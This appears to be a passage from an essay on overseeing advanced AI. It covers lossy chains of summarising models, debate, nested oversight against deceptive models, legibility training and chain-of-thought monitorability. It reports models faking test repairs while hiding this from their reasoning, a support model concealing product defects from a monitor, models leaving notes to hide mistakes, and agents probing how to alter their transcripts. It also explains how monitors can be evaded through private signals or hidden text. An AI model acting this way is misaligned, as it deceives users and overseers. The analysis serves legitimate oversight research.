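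This training method also suggests a way to explain an answer. The person can ask for the ten smaller answers behind it, then for the ten behind any that look doubtful. But the trained model learned to imitate the final answer, so it may not have used those smaller answers to reach its own.

Debate, another proposal from 2018, uses two models that argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. Suppose an answer depends on 1,000 steps, arranged in nested groups of ten. An opponent that can locate a mistake can direct the judge to the group containing it, then to a smaller group, and finally to the faulty step, so the judge never has to read the other 999. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments that compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for its answer and the judge questions it. When the consultant had to defend the wrong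 answer half the time, judges were less accurate than with debate. Human judges often went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, and a chain with only one interpreter at each link is vulnerable to the same problem.

### How losses add up

Losses compound along a chain of intermediaries much as changes to a mind's concepts do over many rewrites. If each link preserves a share r of what matters, and the losses are independent, L links preserve rᴸ. With r = 0.95, ten links preserve about 60%. For ten links to preserve 95%, each would have to preserve about 99.5%. Four links at 95% would preserve about 81%, but each would have to bridge a bigger gap, so it would probably preserve less than 95%.

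*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves a similar result for a signal that loses a constant fraction at each step. A chain that only passes messages along always weakens the signal, so intermediaries can help only if they add something new, such as a fresh look at the evidence.

Real chains don't always follow the formula. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had a language model retell a short news article about library renovations 100 times in a chain, each time with the instruction to share the important parts. About nine of the article's 26 facts remained after 20 retellings, an average loss of roughly 5% per retelling. At that rate, almost none would have remained after 100, but nearly nine did. The easily lost details had gone by the 20th retelling, and the rest were stable.

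An overseer might have wanted those details. The city's name always survived, but half the hedges were gone after one retelling. In another of Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments, ten texts that ranged from very hesitant to absolutely certain ended up sounding almost equally confident. An overseer at the end of such a chain would struggle to tell a guess from an established result.

Editing also loses less than the formula predicts, but it still loses a lot. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models documents from 52 professional fields. Each model made a change and then had to reverse it, for example by splitting a ledger into categories and merging it again. A perfect model would restore the original. The table shows how closely the three best models' documents matched the originals. The prediction assumes that every pair of edits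 does as much damage as the first.

| Model | After 2 edits | Predicted after 20 | Measured after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |

Newer models may do better, and 17 of the 19 already handled Python code almost perfectly.

### What the links are asked to do

How much a message changes as models relay it depends heavily on their instructions. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, asked models to pass on a complete briefing containing twelve facts. After six relays, a strong model preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in every message format, while a much smaller model preserved 61% to 82%. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, found that texts drifted more strongly towards a common style when the instructions were more open-ended.

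Translation shows the same pattern. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. In one story, a lorry driver was fined because his load fell onto a passing car. After ten rounds through Thai, the story said that a bus was fined. After 100, it said that a small car received compensation for a collision with a rock, and it included an explosion. Translation through French distorted the texts much less, and stricter instructions and less random word choice also reduced the distortion.

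An interpreter has to decide what matters, because its purpose is to shorten 8,000 pages to a few. Ghafouri and Ferrara's results suggest that models' default choices are poor for oversight. One remedy is to send the person's question up the chain before any summary comes down. If every link is told that the person wants to know whether anything affected the safety tests, there is less reason to drop a hesitant remark about them. But this doesn't help with problems that the person hasn't thought to ask about.

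### Going back to the source

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested whether consulting the original record helps. The experiment used 56 small text games with hidden rules. In each chain, eight agents played one round each and left the next agent a note of at most 300 characters, enough to state all the rules. For comparison, a single agent played all eight rounds and remembered everything.

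On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most by passing notes, the chain averaged 1.65 points out of 5 in the later rounds, while the single agent averaged 4.24. When each writer could also read the full record of earlier rounds, the chain's average rose to 3.47, although the notes did not get longer. This recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol, and the same change recovered 82% for GPT-6 Astra. Asking for better-organised notes made little difference.

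This happened because some rules took several rounds to work out. A writer who had seen only one round and the previous note didn't know which observations would matter later, and left out ones that did. Similarly, an interpreter that writes each day's report from the previous report could miss a change in the fast mind's behaviour that was too gradual to notice in a single day.

This remedy only partly suits a chain of interpreters, whose lower links are there because they can't follow the source as well as the upper ones. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra, recovered only 40% of its loss by reading the record. A practical compromise would be to keep the record and attach a reference to every claim, so that a lower link could look up a few passages without understanding the whole record.

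Redundancy and checking also help, especially at every link. In the table, each interpreter alone preserves 95%, and the interpreters' omissions are independent.

| At each link | Preserved per link | Preserved after ten links |
|---|---|---|
| One interpreter | 95% | 60% |
| One interpreter and a checker who restores half the omissions | 97.5% | 78% |
| Two interpreters who combine their accounts | 99.75% | 98% |

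If two chains ran separately and combined their accounts only at the end, they would preserve just 84%. Combining accounts works well for omissions, because a point survives if either interpreter mentions it. If the interpreters contradict each other, someone has to consult the source. A false claim introduced before the accounts split will appear in both. When Zeng replaced a name in a briefing with a wrong one, the wrong name survived three more relays in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. Nothing else in the briefing gave the right name, so the relays had no way to correct it.

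### Overseeing stronger systems step by step

These experiments mostly concern messages between models of equal ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens when the overseer is weaker and the system it oversees is trying to deceive it. They gave models Elo ratings, as in chess, for their skill as overseers and as deceivers. An overseer rated G beats a deceiver rated H with probability

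p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the probability that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the probabilities of success at each step.

Smaller steps are easier, but there are more of them. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over a deceiver of equal general ability, but the final target is 800 points more capable than the overseer. In a single step, the overseer is 400 points behind and has a 9% chance of winning. With four steps, it is 200 points ahead each time and has a 76% chance of winning each step, which gives it a 33% chance of winning all four. With ten steps, the chance of winning them all falls to 23%. If the deceiver has the advantage at equal ability, a single step is generally best.

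Engels and colleagues estimated the ratings from four games. For a target 400 points more capable than the first overseer, with the best number of steps, the estimated chances of success were 13.5% in Mafia (where players look for a hidden enemy), 10.0% at finding a backdoor in code, 9.4% in a simulated escape by an AI system, and 51.7% in debate. The debate result is only slightly better than chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

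These figures are discouraging but rough. The researchers measured only single steps and calculated the rest, and the deceivers were models from 2025 or earlier following instructions to deceive. An honest system that tried to help its interpreter should be much easier to follow. The trend was hopeful in debate and the simulated escape, where more capable overseers did better while more capable deceivers did hardly any better. Backdoors showed the opposite trend, mainly because stronger models were more likely to write backdoors that worked.

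There is little practical experience to check these estimates against. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production, and no research on how people could oversee large volumes of AI output.

### When interpreters share a blind spot

The calculation for two interpreters assumed that they miss different things. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that AI monitors are exposed to the same risks as the agents they monitor. Suppose every interpreter overlooks the same 20% of what matters, and each chain preserves 75% of the rest, which is 60% of the total. A second independent chain raises the amount preserved to 75% and a third to 79%, but adding more chains can never raise it above 80%.

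Using interpreters from different companies, with different designs and training data, should help. However, capable models seem to be growing more alike in which things they treat as related, so they may also come to overlook similar things. Simpler tools that don't depend on a language model's judgement, such as a program that lists every file the system changed, could cover some of the gaps.

Overseers can also test a whole chain by planting events in the source and checking whether the person at the other end hears about them. If the person hears about only 12 of 20 planted events, the chain is losing a lot, whatever the tests of individual links suggest. As with the secrets that researchers plant to test activation readers, a good result is less informative than a bad one. Overseers would have to repeat the test often, because if each of ten links is updated once a month, the chain changes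 every three days on average.

### Summaries that people cannot check

A person at the end of the chain may not notice that anything is missing. Ghafouri and Ferrara showed people either original texts or versions that had passed through 100 retellings. People found the retold versions more credible and polished, but remembered fewer facts from them. People may therefore find a poor interpreter more convincing if it writes well.

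If every claim in a summary cites its source, people can check a random sample instead of judging the summary by how it reads. In a summary with 100 claims, five of them false, someone who checks 20 has a 68% chance of finding at least one false claim. This works reasonably well for detecting a careless interpreter. It works less well against a dishonest one that needs only a single false claim, since the same check would find that claim only 20% of the time. A rival interpreter with a reason to expose the claim, as in debate, would be more useful, as long as the two don't cooperate.

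Checking the summary's claims also can't reveal what it leaves out. For that, people have to start from the source. They could read a few of the 8,000 pages at random, with an interpreter's help if necessary, and ask whether the summary had prepared them for what they found.

Organisations may prefer to save the time all this takes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight people achieve, and notes that companies may leave some of their capacity for oversight unused because of its cost. A good interpreter increases that capacity but also makes handing over more work more tempting. If a company's systems do ten times as much work and its staff check the same number of claims as before, the share they check falls to a tenth of what it was.

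## Can AI systems be made to stay intelligible?

Interpreters and activation readers are meant to recover the meaning of systems that nobody built to be understood. Developers could instead train a system to reason clearly, or design it so that it has to work in text, and companies or governments could require this. All of these options require developers to give something up, and in a competitive industry, whether anyone adopts them depends largely on how much.

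### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

In an early attempt at OpenAI, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a strong model, the prover, to solve school maths problems in a way that a much weaker model, the verifier, could check. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. Between rounds, the verifier trained on both kinds of solution so that it learned to detect the latest misleading ones. Without the sneaky role, the helpful prover could have learned to convince the verifier with arguments that sound good whether or not they are right.

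Over the rounds of training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People given little time to check each solution also got better at judging the helpful prover's work, although the training had used no human judgements of clarity. They got worse at judging the sneaky prover's work, so the training had also made that prover better at deceiving people. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, the solutions became harder to check, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes judging them as they did judging solutions from less heavily trained models.

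However, rewarding only correct answers produced the more accurate model. The prover in the game improved only about half as much, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. For example, if rewarding only correct answers raised a model's score from 60% to 80%, the game would raise it to about 70%.

A developer might avoid the tax by having one model find the answer in whatever way works best and another rewrite the solution for readers. This suits maths, where a good proof is convincing however its author found it, but it suits oversight less well. If an agent has deleted someone's files, a second model may give a clear and plausible account that has nothing to do with why the agent deleted them.

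### Training a model to show what it will do

Overseers need a chain of thought that is connected to the model's own behaviour. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, train for this directly, using a quantity called mutual information. If X is the prompt, Z the chain of thought and O the output, it is

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z),

where H measures uncertainty. In other words, it is how much reading the chain of thought helps you predict the output once you have seen the prompt. Suppose a coding model is equally likely to repair a program or to fake the repair by copying in the answers to the tests. That is one bit of uncertainty. A chain of thought that says "now I'll write the code" in both cases removes none of it, and one that always states the real plan removes all of it.

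To estimate this during training, the model writes several chains of thought and outputs for the same prompt. Each pair then earns

reward = (1 / output length) × log [p(output given its own chain) / average p(output given each chain)].

If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of three others, its average probability is 0.275. Its own chain therefore makes it about 2.9 times as likely as average. If every chain makes the output equally likely, this ratio is 1 and the reward is zero. The method also caps the reward for the most informative quarter of the chains, so training concentrates on the vague ones. Training uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

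Mutual information doesn't depend on what words mean to people. The coding model could begin its reasoning with "Well" before every fake repair and "So" before every genuine one, and earn the full reward without telling a reader anything. This is Lewis's signalling game again, with the model as both speaker and listener. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalise changes in which outputs follow a given chain of thought. This keeps the listener close to its original behaviour, much as a frozen partner did for Facebook's bargaining agents. The model is then penalised for giving "Well" a new meaning, but not for using a private convention it already had.

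### Results on three degraded models

The researchers tested the method on three models whose chains of thought had become less useful to monitors. They had trained one, GPT-OSS-120B, to reason in fewer words. A judge model rated its chains from 0 to 4 for completeness and clarity, and the average on hard science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48. Training with the method recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

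The second was a small coding model, Qwen2.5-7B, which had learned to pass the visible tests by cheating and to keep this out of its chain of thought. The third was a customer-support version of GPT-OSS-120B that denied product defects. It had read invented documents about concealing defects and about a monitor that would punish any sign of concealment in its reasoning. The last column below, calculated from the other two, shows roughly how much misbehaviour the monitor missed.

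| Model | Misbehaviour before and after | Share the monitor caught before and after | Missed per 100 cases before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 86% → 27% | 1% → 37% | 85 → 17 |
| Customer support | 56% → 25% | 40% → 93% | 34 → 2 |

Anwar and colleagues write that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability. That description fits the customer-support model better than the other two, since the monitor still missed more than 60% of the coding model's remaining cheats.

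The models also behaved better, although nobody rewarded good behaviour. The coding model had often described a general solution and then written a program that just copied in the expected answers. It could make its chain of thought match its output either by admitting the cheating or by writing the program it described. It mostly wrote the program, and the share of its programs that really worked rose from 11% to 49%.

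Longer chains of thought don't explain the improvement. Rewarding the coding model just for writing more produced chains of about the same length, but the monitor caught only 4% of the cheats. The method also helped a model that nobody had degraded. On one set of harmful requests, a monitor's accuracy at predicting whether the answer would be safe rose from 64% to 75%, even though the chains of thought got shorter.

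An earlier paper on the same objective, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), explains what it can't guarantee. Let Y be the property of the output that an overseer cares about, such as whether a program cheats. Then

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y).

Only the first term on the right helps the overseer, but training rewards the sum. A model could raise the sum by announcing its variable names in advance. In the experiments, however, the sum and the monitors' accuracy generally rose together.

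The objective also concerns what a model does, not why. A model that deliberately did badly on a research task could make its output easy to predict by describing its poor method in full, without mentioning that the failure was deliberate. Nobody yet knows how well the gains survive further training, which is the main question for a system that keeps changing.

### Keeping pressure off the chain of thought

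The usual advice is never to reward or punish what a model writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI compares an unpunished chain of thought to a person's private thoughts. If a model never loses reward for writing "I could fake this test", it isn't being trained to stop writing it. The drawback is that developers give up a useful tool. Punishing a model for writing a plan to cheat might reduce the cheating, but it might only teach the model to leave the plan out.

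The rule can fail even if developers follow it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that penalizing only bad outputs can still make the reasoning less honest. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too, because the same model produces both. Each word also depends on the words before it, so innocent-sounding reasoning makes an innocent-sounding answer more likely and is reinforced when that answer is rewarded. The paper's two remedies improved both monitorability and performance compared with regular training, so fixing this failure may not require sacrificing performance.

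Other routine training choices matter too. Xiong and colleagues found that letting a model write at greater length during training may reduce the gains in monitorability, even when it improves performance. DeepSeek deliberately broke the rule with its R1 model in 2025. The model had been mixing languages in its chain of thought, so the company rewarded it for keeping to one. It reported a slight loss of performance. The change probably made the text easier to read, but rewarding a model for looking readable is the kind of pressure the rule is meant to exclude. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a review of what developers have disclosed about their training, calls readable reasoning a "happy accident" and urges developers to watch for practices that could end it.

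### Limiting what happens between words

Developers can also restrict how much a network computes before it has to write something down. In the earlier example of a 300-step problem, a network that can do 100 steps per token has to write down two intermediate results. One that can do 50 has to write down five, and a looped network that can do all 300 doesn't have to write down any.

*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes going further than a ban on loops by teaching an existing model to stop partway through its layers when the next token is easy to predict. This leaves less room for hidden computation. The idea was still at an early stage.

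Vegesna and Dahal project that refusing extra depth would roughly triple the computing needed for a large training run. Developers can make models somewhat more readable without changing the architecture. Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing overall.

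A limit on looping may also fail to keep reasoning in the text, because models that predict text better can do more in a single pass, without any loops. A limit on results, such as a rule that no model may solve hour-long problems without writing anything, would be harder to get around. But a company might find out that its model breaks this rule only after paying to train it.

### Making agents write to each other

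*What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026) cites a July 2026 study in which experimental agents that exchanged activations finished tasks four times as fast as agents that used text. They were also up to 14.6% more accurate and generated 71% to 84% fewer tokens. Requiring agents to write to each other gives up these savings in time and tokens.

It also doesn't guarantee that people will understand the messages. Agents can give ordinary words private meanings, as they did with "clean null", and experiments have shown that models can hide information in text that looks innocent. Overseers could have a separate, frozen model reword each message before it arrives. If the agents then did much worse, the original wording probably contained information that an ordinary reader would miss. Rewording adds a step to every message, though, and would sometimes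 garble harmless jargon.

Readable messages can also be dishonest. According to Scribner, OpenAI disclosed in September that some models had left instructions for their future selves to hide mistakes from users. But investigators could at least read those instructions, which would have been far harder to find if they had been written as a list of numbers.

### What companies and regulators require

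Microsoft has proposed the most explicit rules. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft meant to guide the company's own models from 2027. The draft bars the models from hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*) and from using neuralese to reason or to communicate with other AI systems. Baronchelli quotes the draft's justification: "if humans can't understand it, humans can't oversee it."

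The principle behind the ban is clear, but Microsoft will have to say how much unwritten reasoning is too much, because every neural network does most of its work in activations. A model also can't comply just by trying to, because compliance depends largely on the architecture and training its developers choose.

Microsoft's policy report *AI Safety Can't Wait* (8 December 2026) recommends that governments set graduated limits on AI research that runs without human direction. According to Baronchelli, it would make the ability to monitor agents a condition for giving them more autonomy in research and development, so a company would first have to show that it can follow their work. The report also calls for independent evidence of agents' actions, since their own accounts may be false. In the Hugging Face incident, agents looked into how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts.

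Smith (2026), Microsoft's president, warns in *AI safety can't wait* that models increasingly reason internally instead of writing out their steps. Scribner notes that Smith didn't say which agents are already communicating in neuralese, or how common it is. The public evidence of such communication still comes from controlled experiments.

The 2025 position paper on chain-of-thought monitoring asked developers to measure monitorability and report it. Constantin (2026) explains in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the EU's code of practice turns this request into a filing to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Filing a report with the office also doesn't make it public, so outside researchers may be unable to compare companies.

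This is one reason for developers to publish how much their models can do without written reasoning, as draganover has asked them to do. The figure is easy to understand, and a company could use it to set a numerical limit in a promise such as OpenAI's not to let monitorability decline "beyond a limit". Developers would need a shared set of tasks, because current estimates vary with the tasks testers choose. Testers would also have to check that a model wasn't deliberately doing badly.

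Lawyers also have reason to want readable systems. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that capability must not come at the expense of scrutiny. After an incident, for example, investigators will want to know whether an agent misunderstood its instructions or knowingly ignored them, but its actions may look the same either way.

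### Would a readable system lose the race?

A company that keeps its systems readable may fall behind one that doesn't. If unreadable agents finish research sooner, their developer can build the next generation sooner, and the gap may grow. Each company then has a reason to give up readability, even if all of them would prefer that none did.

The strength of this argument depends on how much performance or efficiency developers must give up to keep systems intelligible. For today's text-based models, the sacrifice looks fairly small. Anwar and colleagues recovered some of what shorter reasoning had lost while keeping most of the savings, and the remedies for output training even improved performance. Refusing designs that bypass text could mean giving up much more, judging by the fourfold speed-up for wordless agents and the threefold gain projected for deep networks. But the first figure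 comes from experimental agents and the second from a long extrapolation.

A fourfold speed-up in reasoning and messages would make a whole project less than four times as fast, because research agents also spend time waiting for experiments to run. If reasoning and messages take 40 days of a 100-day project, the speed-up saves 30 days, so the project runs about 1.4 times as fast. If they take only 10 days, it runs about 1.08 times as fast.

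A leading company could bear the cost of keeping its AI's reasoning readable alone if that cost is small. If the company is six months ahead and a rival with unreadable agents progresses 10% faster, the rival needs five years to catch up. If the rival progresses 40% faster, it needs only 15 months. Readable reasoning also recoups some of its cost, since engineers can use it to find out why a training run or an agent went wrong.

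If keeping models readable turns out to put a company at a large disadvantage, readability will probably depend on an agreement that holds every company to the same limit, so that none loses ground to the others. *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) quotes Smith describing a race that "has no clear finish line and is being run without rules", and reports his doubt that the industry can fix this by itself. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in September that coordination would mean telling third parties how capable each company's models are. An outside tester could measure what a model does without written reasoning while learning little about its design, which might make companies more willing to take part.

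Such an agreement could still fail if a major developer or a country stayed outside it. It would also have to cover models that companies use only internally. Developers are probably most tempted to drop readable text from these models, because they help to build the next ones and customers never see their reasoning. Microsoft has called for mandatory government testing before release, which wouldn't cover internal models, but the condition it proposes on research autonomy would.
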